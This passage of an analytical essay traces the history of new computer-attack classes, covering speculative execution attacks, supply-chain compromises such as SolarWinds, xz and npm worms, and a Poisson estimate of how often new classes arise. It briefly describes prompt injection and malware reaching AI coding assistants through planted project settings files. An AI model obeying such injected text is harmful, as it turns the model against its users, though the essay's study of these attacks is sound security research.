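The Pentium Pro, Intel's first processor to combine speculative and out-of-order execution, went on sale in 1995, so the weakness had been in mass use for about 22 years when it was disclosed. Disclosure came about 13 years after Percival's list of ingredients and just over five months after Fogh's negative result.

These dates fit poorly with a constant chance of discovery. If researchers had been finding this flaw at a steady average of once every 22 years, the chance of even one more discovery within six months of the first would have been roughly 2%. Gruss, Lipp and Schwarz count three more in that time. The chance of discovery must have risen steeply, plausibly because tools improved and interest grew. A long period without discoveries is therefore weak evidence that an assumption is safe, particularly if few people have had the means to test it.

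Four teams found the same class, so a count of classes should include it once, and their overlap does not prove that new classes arrive in bursts. The overlap was visible only because the embargo nominally lasted 222 days. If Horn had published in June, there would have been no later discoveries to record. Other classes may have been just as ready to be found and still have been recorded with a single discoverer.

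A much larger burst of work followed publication, with hundreds of papers within a few years, nearly all on variants, defences or ways of classifying both. Counting announcements would therefore greatly overstate the number of new attack classes after 2018.

### A new class made of old parts

Kocher and colleagues call Spectre "a new class of microarchitectural attacks", but they also write that their attacks "combine methodology from side channel attacks, fault attacks, and return-oriented programming". In a fault attack, the attacker makes the hardware malfunction, traditionally by disturbing the power supply, and learns from the faulty result. In Spectre, the attacker causes a false prediction instead. Like return-oriented programming, Spectre uses fragments of code already in the victim's memory, but it does not need a vulnerability to reach them.

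Later writers differ on how new speculative execution attacks are. Randal calls them a small step beyond 70 years of hardware research, and classifies them primarily as fault attacks that use a side channel to carry the result. Gruss calls transient-execution attacks an entirely new field, and argues that they are not side-channel attacks because they leak the secret itself rather than metadata. Gruss helped discover the attacks, and Randal wants chip designers to accept that they no longer have an excuse, so each has a reason for the emphasis. They hardly disagree on the facts, since Gruss also treats side channels as a building block.

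Under the working definition, an attack built from old parts can still count as new. Speculative execution attacks meet the first condition because designers of processors, operating systems and browsers had all assumed that discarded work was harmless. They meet the second because fixing software bugs did not help when the victim's code was already correct, and code written to resist cache timing attacks could still leak when the processor ran it in an order its author never intended. New combinations of old parts usually fail the second condition because defenders can remove one of the parts. Here the parts were prediction and shared caches, which makers could not remove without giving up much of the speed of modern computers.

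Meltdown and Spectre seem better counted as one class, dated to 2018, though a strict reader could defend two. Both attacks break the same assumption, and both Randal and Gruss treat them as branches of one family. But the discoverers split their planned joint paper because the attacks' properties and remedies differed so much. KAISER stops Meltdown but not Spectre, and a difference in defences was the reason for separating SQL injection from buffer overflows.

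### Eight years of variants

By 2020 Gruss could classify the known Spectre attacks by which of four kinds of predictor they exploited. Most later attacks have defeated a particular protection rather than broken a new assumption. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) presented an attack that crosses the boundary between programs and the kernel even with every Spectre protection switched on.

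Three more results appeared between August and September 2026. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reported that two MIT researchers had bypassed protections from both Intel and AMD. They exploited a gap of a few nanoseconds between when the processor's state is cleaned and when it is next used, and read the Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel chose to pay a bounty instead.

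Cloudflare Workers runs programs from thousands of customers inside a single process, which is faster than using separate processes but less safe. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledged that there was no known complete defence against Spectre, and aimed to make attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile. The company introduced a detector that moved suspicious programs into their own processes. An attack demonstrated at the time leaked 2 bits a minute.

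Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, raised that to as much as 12 bits a second, 360 times faster, at 99% accuracy. They used the attack to steal an access token they had planted in their own test program. The detector's designers had wrongly assumed that an attack would be too slow to steal anything before detection, and that all Spectre attacks would look clearly different from normal programs. The detector acted only after a program's run had ended, and the researchers could make one run last for many hours. Their network traffic also diluted the signal the detector measured.

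The researchers ran the attack under favourable conditions, at night when the servers were lightly loaded (The Hacker News, *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second*, 2026). Cloudflare found no sign of real attackers using the method over the previous three years, and had added stronger protections before publication. The company describes the problem as a limitation of its implementation, while the paper calls it a fundamental limit of the detection method. Cloudflare is partly right, because checking programs while they run should fix the timing problem. But the paper is more convincing about signatures, because a detector that looks for the signature of known attacks will always be exposed to an attack with a different one.

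The third result, *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), came from VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam. Kovacs (2026) reported it on 29 September in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*. It concerns just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program is running and later reuse the space for other code. The processor may keep a prediction from the old code and apply it to the new code. On recent Intel processors, the group used this to leak 8 bytes a second from the Linux kernel, despite all the enabled protections, and recovered the hash of the administrator's password. An attack on Firefox looked feasible but needed more work. In Oracle's GraalVM, the old predictions disappeared before the group could use them.

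### Why the fixes did not close the class

Meltdown had one main cause, a permission check that took effect too late, and Randal says that designers can now prevent it with a reasonable loss of speed. Spectre has no such single cause. An attacker needs a predictor to mislead and a shared part of the processor through which to leak the secret, and Randal warns that potentially any predictor and any shared part will do. Randal lists 17 kinds of channel besides the ordinary data caches. Combining these with Gruss's four predictors gives 68 possible pairs. Many may be impractical, but a fix for one pair does not necessarily affect the others.

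The attacker can also mistrain the predictor either from their own program or from inside the victim's, a distinction Gruss draws. Keeping each program's predictions separate helps against the first kind of attack but not against the second.

A fix may appear to stop a leak without doing so. In the 2017 tests, KAISER appeared to stop two separate leaks, but Gruss's group later found that it had stopped only one. The other came from speculation inside the kernel and had disappeared from the tests because the patched kernel happened to contain slightly different code. According to *SpecIBT* (2026), attacks that bypass Spectre defences often exploit implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, or overly optimistic assumptions. Such attacks still sometimes succeed against Linux, despite years of work by many developers.

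Kocher and colleagues predicted in 2018 that sound solutions would require changing processor designs and the specifications programmers rely on. Five years later, Randal found that products on sale offered "no more than meager protections" against Spectre. When VUSec reported Branch Target Reuse, hardware makers replied that their chips could already clear old predictions and that software should use this feature. Linux and Oracle have since deployed their own mitigations.

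## Supply-chain compromises

Supply-chain compromises surprised defenders even though a US Air Force report, "Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis", had described the idea in 1974 and Ken Thompson's lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" had repeated it in 1984. Speculative execution attacks, by contrast, were a surprise because hardly anyone had noticed the weakness.

A *supply-chain compromise* reaches its target through software, hardware or updates that the target trusts. The attacker alters a product before it arrives, and the victim installs the altered version, often while following good advice to keep software up to date. The attack breaks the assumption that a product from a trusted supplier is what the supplier meant to ship.

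This section leaves out attacks that exploit accidental flaws in widely used software, although many writers count them as supply-chain compromises. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the 2023 attack on MOVEit Transfer as a model case, in which a single zero-day in the file-transfer product exposed more than 2,500 organisations. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) discusses Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a popular logging library, alongside real cases of tampering. The makers of both products shipped the code they meant to ship, but it contained a flaw. Counting such flaws would make any serious vulnerability in widely used software a supply-chain compromise.

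### An idea from 1974

Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two Air Force officers, spent 1972 and 1973 looking for ways to break into the early operating system Multics. *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) reported ordinary flaws, which programmers could fix, and discussed *trap doors*, hidden entrances that someone builds on purpose.

One of these concerned the compiler, the program that translates source code into the object code a machine runs. A trap door that exists only in the object code is invisible to anyone who reads the source, but it disappears when somebody recompiles the source. Karger and Schell pointed out that a trap door in the compiler could survive recompilation, even of the whole system, by reinserting the hidden code each time. They gave this possibility only a few lines. But in *Thirty Years Later*, their retrospective on the project, Karger and Schell (2002) rated the project's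 demonstration that malicious software could subvert the system's protections as considerably more important than any individual flaw.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force document, which notes to an online edition of the lecture identify as the Multics report. Thompson's compiler would also pass the trick on to new versions of itself, so a reviewer could read every line of source code, including the compiler's own, and find no trace of it.

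Thompson's moral, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He used a compiler as his example, but said he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even the lowest levels of the hardware. Since inspecting the code could not show whether it was trustworthy, he suggested that it might be more important to trust the people who wrote it.

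The first known case outside a demonstration came in 2009, 35 years after Karger and Schell's report, when a virus infected the tools of programmers who used the Delphi language. Programs built with those tools carried the virus to other Delphi programmers, but it did little except spread. *Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016) cites it as a real example of what the lecture described.

### From XcodeGhost to ChainDrop

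Larger cases followed. The last column gives the time from the first altered release to its discovery, except where it says otherwise.

| Year | Case | What the victims trusted | Scale | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | XcodeGhost | Unofficial copies of Apple's programming tools | About 128 million people downloaded infected apps | About six months |
| 2017 | NotPetya | Updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program | About $10 billion in damage, by a US government estimate | About ten weeks |
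| 2017 | CCleaner | A signed release of a PC clean-up tool | About 2.3 million users | About four weeks |
| 2020 | SolarWinds | Signed updates to network-management software | Some 18,000 customers installed it | Almost nine months |
| 2021 | Dependency confusion | The names of software packages | More than 35 companies | None: a researcher's authorised test |
| 2024 | xz | A compression tool included in most Linux systems | Mainly test versions of Linux | About five weeks |
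| 2025 | Shai-Hulud | Packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry | More than 500 packages in September, 796 in November | About a day, for the September wave |
| March 2026 | Trivy | A security scanner | More than 1,000 cloud environments | Five days at the European Commission |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop | Packages in npm | At least 444 packages | 43 minutes |

XcodeGhost is the closest to Thompson's scenario. Apple's servers were slow in China, so some developers there downloaded Apple's development tools from other sites. Attackers had altered these copies to add malicious code to every app built with them. The developers signed the apps and sent them to Apple, whose reviewers let them into the App Store.

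In 2017 attackers who controlled M.E.Doc's updates used them to release NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies far outside Ukraine. The attackers who compromised CCleaner were more selective. They had access to millions of computers but sent further malware to only about 40, at large technology companies. Similarly, 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the altered update, but the attackers went on to break into only about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The number of installations is therefore the number of victims an attacker could have chosen, which may be hundreds of times the number they did choose.

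The researcher Alex Birsan published an attack method called *dependency confusion* in February 2021. Companies often combine their own private packages with public ones from a registry. Birsan found that some tools would fetch a stranger's public package if it had the same name as a company's private one. Attackers used the method against PyTorch, a machine-learning library, in December 2022. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) lists that hijacking among the high-impact cases.

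In the xz case, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor might well have reached the stable versions of Linux that run most servers.

The Shai-Hulud malware started with a phishing email that tricked an npm developer into giving away a password, according to Trend Micro. It then searched infected computers for other developers' credentials and used these to infect those developers' packages too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the November version reached packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads. This version could also delete a user's files if it failed to spread or send out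 what it had stolen, though there is no evidence that every infection did so.

### The largest case of 2026

ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, had the greatest potential reach. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours on 4 August. The three most popular packages alone had about 450 million downloads a week, more than twenty times the total for Shai-Hulud's November version. But Aikido, a Belgian security company, found at least 868 packages, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

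The widely reported install figure in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) measures how popular the packages were, not how many computers the worm infected. The malicious version of keyv, the most popular package, was available for about 100 minutes. At its usual rate, keyv would have been downloaded about 1.5 million times in that period, and many of those downloads would have been of an older, clean version. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in 10 separate environments, although that count includes only what one company could see.

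The attack on Trivy has better evidence of victims. In March the criminal group TeamPCP altered this scanner, which organisations run to find security problems in their software. One user was LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to over 100 AI language models, and the group used its stolen access to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* gives good reason to doubt several August reports that described the whole affair as an attack on LiteLLM. The security firm SOCRadar identified 2,188 affected organisations, and 95% of them had lost data before the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared. Another firm, CloudSEK, put the number of affected organisations above 2,500, but SecurityWeek quotes a warning that this figure is a reconstruction of who was exposed.

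The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the attackers used Trivy to obtain a key to the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security staff noticed the breach on 24 March, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026). The stolen data may concern 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that the security company Mandiant estimated the campaign had reached more than 1,000 cloud environments.

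The fall in time to discovery in the table, from months to minutes, may overstate how much faster defenders have become. They probably have improved, because several companies now scan new npm packages as they appear. But a worm that republishes hundreds of packages in a morning is also much easier to notice than a spy who waits. The table also includes only discovered attacks, and a quiet one from 2025 or 2026 may still be running.

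### Defences and their limits

A supplier can usually fix a vulnerability by correcting the code and sending out an update. This works less well after a supply-chain compromise, because the original code may have nothing wrong with it and customers have just learned that the supplier's updates can be dangerous. Attackers also keep whatever the malicious version stole, even after it is removed. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some keys stolen through Trivy still worked almost five months later, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

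Defenders have therefore tried to establish where a product came from and whether anyone changed it on the way. The oldest method is *signing*. The supplier attaches a cryptographic signature to a release, and the customer's computer checks that the file came from the supplier and hasn't changed since it was signed. This doesn't protect against changes made before signing. At SolarWinds, the attackers altered the software while the company was building it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the source code was clean and that the company signed the result with its own certificate. The CCleaner and XcodeGhost attacks had already shown the same limit.

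*Reproducible builds* address the step that was compromised at SolarWinds, compiling the source code. If everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, an outsider can compile it independently and compare the result with the official release. This could in principle have revealed the tampering at SolarWinds, but its customers did not have the source. The xz project did publish its source, but part of the backdoor was only in the archive that Linux distributors used, not in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt xz from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor. To find the discrepancy, they also had to compare the archive with the repository, which hardly anyone did.

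Thompson's compiler is a harder case, because two people who use the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted result. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, David A. Wheeler set out a full answer, which uses a second, independent compiler to check the first. It works as long as the same trick is not hidden in both.

A *provenance record* is a signed statement of which source code and which automated process produced a release. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen password-like token to publish malicious versions of axios, another popular npm package. According to Likhith, the missing provenance records were the clearest sign that something was wrong. The ChainDrop attackers instead took over a maintainer's account on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its source. They put the malicious code there and let the project's own system build and publish it, so the release had a genuine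 provenance record. Likhith writes that provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized", where a commit is a recorded change to the source.

The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* says that every malicious version had valid provenance, which seems exaggerated. Likhith confirms this for the first 11 packages, but the worm published the other 433 with stolen credentials. Microsoft found that many of the malicious versions matched no change in the source code. A strict check might have stopped many of these if anyone had required one. But provenance failed for the first 11 packages, which included the three most popular.

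Suppliers can also publish a list of a product's components, known as a software bill of materials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep one. The list lets an organisation check within hours whether it uses a compromised component, but only after somebody has discovered the compromise.

Waiting to install new versions may be the most effective defence against the npm worms. Microsoft recommends a setting that makes npm ignore versions below a chosen age, and a delay of one day would have been enough to avoid ChainDrop. The same delay would not have helped against SolarWinds, which went undetected for almost nine months. Customers who delay an update also go without its security fixes in the meantime.

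### Whether any of these was a new class

Karger and Schell's trap door meets the working definition because it breaks a widely shared assumption and gets past the defences of its time. People checked whether a system was safe by reading its source or recompiling it, and neither would have worked against this trap door. The later cases break the same assumption, so the question is whether any also break a different one.

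SolarWinds does not seem to have introduced a new class of attack. It got past signing, by then a standard defence, but a corrupted compiler would too, because signing only protects against changes made after the signature. The new element between 2017 and 2020 was scale. In 1974 a corrupted version of Multics could have reached only a handful of computers, whereas a supplier in 2020 could send an update to thousands of organisations automatically.

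Dependency confusion has a better claim to being a new class of attack, though it is more plausibly a variant of an older one. The victims' tools fetched packages from the wrong supplier because the tools' designers had assumed that a package's name was enough to identify it. No supplier shipped anything it had not meant to ship. The remedy is different as well, since a company has to reserve its names or tell its tools where to look. But Unix users had learned decades earlier that a computer may run the wrong program if an attacker puts one with the right name where the system looks first. Package registries made a version of that attack possible over the internet.

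Trend Micro singled out Shai-Hulud for its ability to spread by itself. This was new to npm, but the Delphi virus had spread from one developer's tools to another's in 2009, and internet worms date from the 1980s. When ChainDrop appeared 11 months after Shai-Hulud, Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that its methods were not new. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such worms as having gone "from novel to ordinary" within the year.

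AI coding tools have opened another route. Microsoft found that ChainDrop could add settings files to a victim's projects, which might restart the malware when a colleague opened the project in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, or Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor. Here too, the victim trusts files that seem to come from a colleague, as people did when they opened infected Word documents in the 1990s. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's warning that attackers are also starting to probe AI-based coding systems.

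The cases in the table add no new class of attack, though dependency confusion is the most debatable. But individual attacks have become very numerous. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* cites a count of more than 1.2 million malicious packages in four registries by 2026.

### Why a published idea still surprised people

Thompson's lecture is among the best-known texts in computer security, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. One reason is that the lecture gave defenders little they could act on. Nobody can write all their own software, and Wheeler's full answer to the compiler problem came 25 years later, so most organisations could only keep trusting their suppliers.

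Ordinary flaws such as buffer overflows were also plentiful for a long time, so few attackers needed to go to the trouble of corrupting a supplier. Defenders responded to those flaws by installing updates quickly and automatically. This was sensible, since far more attacks used known flaws than altered updates, but it also meant that one corrupted update could reach more victims sooner. Defenders knew that such an attack was possible but misjudged how likely it had become and how much damage it could do.

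A count that dates each class of attack by its first publication puts supply-chain compromise in 1974 and records nothing new in 2017 or 2020, when it did some of its worst damage. The publication date shows when defenders could first have known about the problem, but it is a much weaker guide to when they needed a defence. A working demonstration of code reuse followed the first description within about two months, while supply-chain compromise was described 35 years before the Delphi virus and 43 years before NotPetya.

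## Counting new classes since the 1970s

The three case histories describe three new classes: supply-chain compromise in 1974, code reuse in 1997 and speculative execution attacks in 2018. Calculating a rate requires a list of candidates from a fixed period, all judged by the same definition, rather than three famous cases.

The list below has 19 candidates. It is an original count, not a published dataset, and someone else could reasonably draw it up differently. The candidates are attacks on computers that security researchers commonly treat as a distinct kind. The list leaves out tricks played on people, such as phishing, as well as floods of traffic, mathematical breaks of ciphers, and viruses and worms, which are mainly ways of spreading. The period runs from the start of 1970 to the end of 2026, or 57 years. Starting in 1972, when the first candidate appeared, would have slightly inflated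 the rate.

"First known use" means the earliest well-documented use outside a laboratory or an authorised test. "By" before a date means that earlier use is likely. The last column gives the totals that include each entry.

| Candidate | First public description | First known use | Assumption it broke | Nearest precursor | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 1972 | 1988 | Data written to a buffer stays inside it | None known | All |
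| Supply-chain compromise | 1974 | 2009 | A trusted supplier's product is what the supplier meant to ship | Trojan horse programs | All |
| Timing attacks | December 1995 | No clear record | The time a calculation takes reveals very little about the key | Covert timing channels | All |
| Fault attacks | September 1996 | By early 1996 | A tamper-resistant chip keeps its secrets when it miscalculates | Pay-TV hackers' own methods | All |
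| Code reuse | June 1997 | By 2010 | Attackers who cannot add code cannot compute freely | Overflows that change a return address | All |
| Power analysis | June 1998 | No clear record | A chip reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs | Timing attacks | Moderate, generous |
| Padding oracles | August 1998 | By 2010 | It is harmless to report that an encrypted message is malformed | Theoretical attacks using chosen messages | Moderate, generous |
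| SQL injection | December 1998 | February 2000 | Text typed into a form is only text | Commands slipped to the operating system | All |
| Format strings | September 1999 | 2000 | Text that a program prints is only text | Memory corruption | Generous |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | By 2005 | A trusted site's page contains only what the site put there | Hostile scripts on message boards | Moderate, generous |
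| Request forgery | June 2001 | By 2008 | A request from a user's browser is one the user meant to send | The "confused deputy" problem, 1988 | All |
| Request smuggling | June 2005 | No clear record | Servers that pass on a request agree where it ends | Evasion of intrusion detectors, 1998 | All |
| Return-oriented programming | October 2007 | By 2010 | Existing code gives an attacker only limited power | Code reuse | Generous |
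| Unsafe deserialisation | 2009 | By December 2015 | Loading saved data runs nothing harmful | Return-oriented programming | Moderate, generous |
| Rowhammer | June 2014 | None known | Reading one memory address leaves the others unchanged | Disturbance errors in flash memory | Moderate, generous |
| Spectre | January 2018 | None confirmed | Work that a processor discards is harmless | Cache timing attacks | All |
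| Meltdown | January 2018 | None confirmed | A forbidden read reveals nothing | Cache timing attacks | Generous |
| Dependency confusion | February 2021 | December 2022 | A package's name identifies its supplier | Planted programs with familiar names | Generous |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | September 2022 | An AI model treats the text it processes only as text | SQL injection | Moderate, generous |

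### Where the dates come from

In 1972, James P. Anderson's planning study for the US Air Force described memory corruption. Shostack + Friends' *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes the passage, in which code that fails to check addresses lets a user overwrite part of the system's control program and seize the machine. The first known use came 16 years later. On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm spread across the internet, partly through a buffer overflow, according to van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues in *Memory Errors*. They also date format string attacks to a message Tymm Twillman posted on the Bugtraq mailing list on 20 September 1999. In these attacks a program mistakes a user's text for instructions for formatting its output, which can let the user write anywhere in its memory.

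Timing, fault and power attacks, which recover secret keys without breaking the cipher's mathematics, all appeared within two and a half years. Paul Kocher, who later helped discover Spectre, announced the timing attack first. In *Announce*, a message dated 10 December 1995, Kocher (1995) warned that an attacker could find keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages. Netscape paid a $1,000 bug bounty for the finding. In the full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher acknowledged that people already knew timing could leak data, but he showed that accidental variations could reveal an entire key, far more than intuition suggested.

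Fault attacks are the only entry whose first known use came before publication. On 25 September 1996 the research company Bellcore announced what its *Now, Smart Cards Can Leak Secrets* (1996) called a "new threat model". Three researchers had worked out mathematically how a chip's wrong answers could expose its key, but had not yet tried this on a physical device. Two months later, *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) reported that amateur pay-TV hackers were already making smartcards malfunction on purpose. In April 1997, *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) added that these hackers had known the method "for at least a year", so they knew it at least five months before Bellcore's announcement. The hackers used it to get data out of the cards, but the mathematics for deriving a key from one faulty signature seems to have been new.

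Kocher announced power analysis on 9 June 1998 in a message titled *Differential Power Analysis*. He explained that a chip's power consumption varies with the work it is doing, and said that probably no smartcard on the market was immune. In *Introduction to differential power analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) write that this broke the assumption that devices handling secrets reveal nothing beyond their specified inputs and outputs. They also mention TEMPEST, a classified US programme to stop equipment leaking information through electromagnetic signals, so governments knew of a closely related problem before the public did.

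In August 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a server's error messages could help an attacker decrypt a message without the key. Serge Vaudenay extended the idea to another common kind of encryption in 2002. Many people know only the later version, but the table uses the earlier date, as it does for code reuse. Microsoft reported limited attacks of this type on websites in September 2010.

Four more entries came from the web. One is SQL injection, which Jeff Forristal described in an article published on Christmas Day 1998, according to eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009). The first use in the table is also Forristal's. *How I hacked PacketStorm*, written under the alias rain forest puppy, describes getting administrative access to a security site's discussion forum, along with some 800 passwords. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies the alias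 as Forristal's. Other people may have used the method earlier without saying so. An IBM researcher told eWeek in 2009 that criminals had learned to exploit it broadly only in the previous year or so.

Cross-site scripting plants an attacker's script in a page from a site that the visitor trusts. CERT's *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*, an advisory that several US government bodies issued jointly on 2 February 2000, made the attack widely known. Peter Watkins named cross-site request forgery on Bugtraq in June 2001. In this attack, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. By 2008 attackers were using it to change the settings of home routers in Mexico. Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein and two colleagues described request smuggling in June 2005. It exploits differences in how two servers determine where one visitor's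 request ends and the next begins.

Unsafe deserialisation is the hardest entry to assign a year. Programs often save their internal data in a file or message and rebuild it later. In 2009 Stefan Esser showed that an attacker who supplies the saved data can sometimes make a PHP program run its own code in a harmful order. Reports of similar flaws in Java are a little older, so 2009 could be a few years late. By December 2015 attackers were using the method on websites built with Joomla, a publishing system. Simon Willison named the most recent entry, prompt injection, in September 2022, and within days strangers were using it to take over an automated Twitter account.

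### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. As manufacturers fitted more cells onto each chip, the cells came closer together. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that a program could corrupt data in a row it never touched by repeatedly reading nearby rows. The paper describes the broken assumption as memory isolation, meaning that access to one address should not affect data stored at others. Programs, operating systems and the barriers between users all depend on it.

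The group tested 129 memory modules and found the RowHammer flaw in 110 of them. According to *RowHammer* (2016), the earliest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. The flaw was about four years old when the group published its findings in 2014. This is far less than the 22 years for speculative execution, because the flaw came from shrinking the chips, so older chips did not have it.

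Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, says that the industry knew about the problem in 2012, and that the group already knew of similar disturbance errors in flash memory, the type used in USB sticks. One conference rejected the paper in 2013, and another accepted it in 2014, although two of the six reviewers opposed it.

The paper suggested that somebody could build an attack on this effect, but did not include one. Nine months later, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) built two. One took control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program. The other escaped from Native Client, which ran untrusted code inside a protective barrier after checking that the code was safe. They point out that this check assumed memory doesn't change unless something writes to it.

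Rowhammer has since produced many variants. Memory makers built in protections and advertised a new generation of chips as free of the problem, but Mutlu's group refuted that claim in 2020. Kaspersky's *GPUThor* (September 2026) reported a Canadian demonstration of an attack that could in theory get past error-correcting memory. Like the later Spectre attacks, these variants don't count as new classes.

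Rowhammer is less obviously separate from the fault attacks of 1996, since both exploit hardware errors. Bellcore's researchers had in mind an attacker who holds the device and can expose it to radiation or the wrong voltage. Chip makers could respond with sensors and tougher packaging, but these don't stop Rowhammer, in which a program causes the errors from inside. Rowhammer therefore meets the working definition, but someone who states the assumption as "the hardware works correctly" would count the two as one class.

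### Three totals

The moderate total applies the working definition as it stands, with its two conditions of a broken shared assumption and a failure of existing defences. Fifteen entries pass. The four that fail are:

- Format strings. Canaries may miss them, but a memory-safe language prevents the memory corruption they cause. The heap overflow failed the definition for the same reason.
- Return-oriented programming, which belongs to the same class as the code reuse of 1997.
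- Meltdown, which shares a class with Spectre.
- Dependency confusion, which is more plausibly a variant of an older attack.

The generous count adds these four back and includes all 19 entries. A reader might prefer it because each of the four surprised competent people and needed its own remedy.

The strict total is nine classes, after merging entries that break the same assumption when it is stated more broadly. Power analysis and padding oracles join timing attacks, because in all three a system's behaviour reveals a secret. Rowhammer joins fault attacks. Unsafe deserialisation joins code reuse, since both make a program's own code do the harm. Cross-site scripting and prompt injection join SQL injection, because in each case text that should be data acts as an instruction.

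Some of these decisions were close. Spectre could have been grouped with timing attacks, but it is also partly a fault attack, so it does not fit in a single group. Power analysis could have been left out of the moderate total, since Kocher's timing paper already suggested that one of its remedies might also help against power consumption leaks. But the most obvious remedy for timing attacks, making every operation take the same time, does not hide how much power the chip draws.

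Rain forest puppy wrote in 2000 that programmers already knew not to pass a user's text to a system command, but that many were unaware of the same danger in database queries. A reader could therefore group SQL injection with the earlier attack in a single injection class that began before 1998. That would change a date in the strict total, but not the total.

Anyone who disagrees with a decision can recount easily. Each class added or removed changes the rate by about 0.018 a year.

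### From totals to a rate

The simplest way to turn a count into a forecast is the *Poisson model*, which assumes that events arrive independently and at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per year. The chance of no event in t years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose a list has 12 classes in 50 years, a rate of 0.24 a year. Over three years, λt is 0.72 and e^(−0.72) is about 0.49, so the chance of at least one new class is about 51%.

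Twelve events are few enough for luck to matter. A count of 12 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true average were 6.2 classes per 50 years, and a count of 12 or fewer would be equally unusual if it were 21. Dividing both averages by 50 gives a 95% range of about 0.12 to 0.42 new classes a year.

The same calculation gives the following results for the three totals. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the lowest and highest estimates of the rate.

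| Total | Classes in 57 years | Rate per year | 95% range | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.30 | 38% (19% to 59%) |
| Moderate | 15 | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.43 | 55% (36% to 73%) |
| Generous | 19 | 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.52 | 63% (45% to 79%) |

A new class has therefore appeared every three to six years on average. The chance of at least one appearing over ten years is 79% based on the strict total and 93% based on the moderate total.

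These ranges allow for luck, but assume that the list is right and that the model fits. Neither is quite true.

### Where the model fits badly

New classes have not appeared at a constant rate. In the moderate total, two date from the 1970s, none from the 1980s, six from the 1990s, four from the 2000s, two from the 2010s and one so far from the 2020s. Eight of the 15 appeared between December 1995 and June 2001, after more than 21 years without any. If 15 events fell at random across 57 years, the chance of a gap that long anywhere in that period would be a little over 1%.

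The classes were not independent either. Kocher announced two of the 15 and helped discover a third. New technology also brings several classes at once. Four of the classes need the web, and they appeared within seven years of one another. Publication also prompts a lot of quick follow-up work, as it did with speculative execution. Bellcore had said that its fault attack did not work against secret-key ciphers such as DES, then the US standard. 23 days later, Biham and Shamir (1996), in *A New Cryptanalytic Attack on DES*, announced a fault attack that worked on them.

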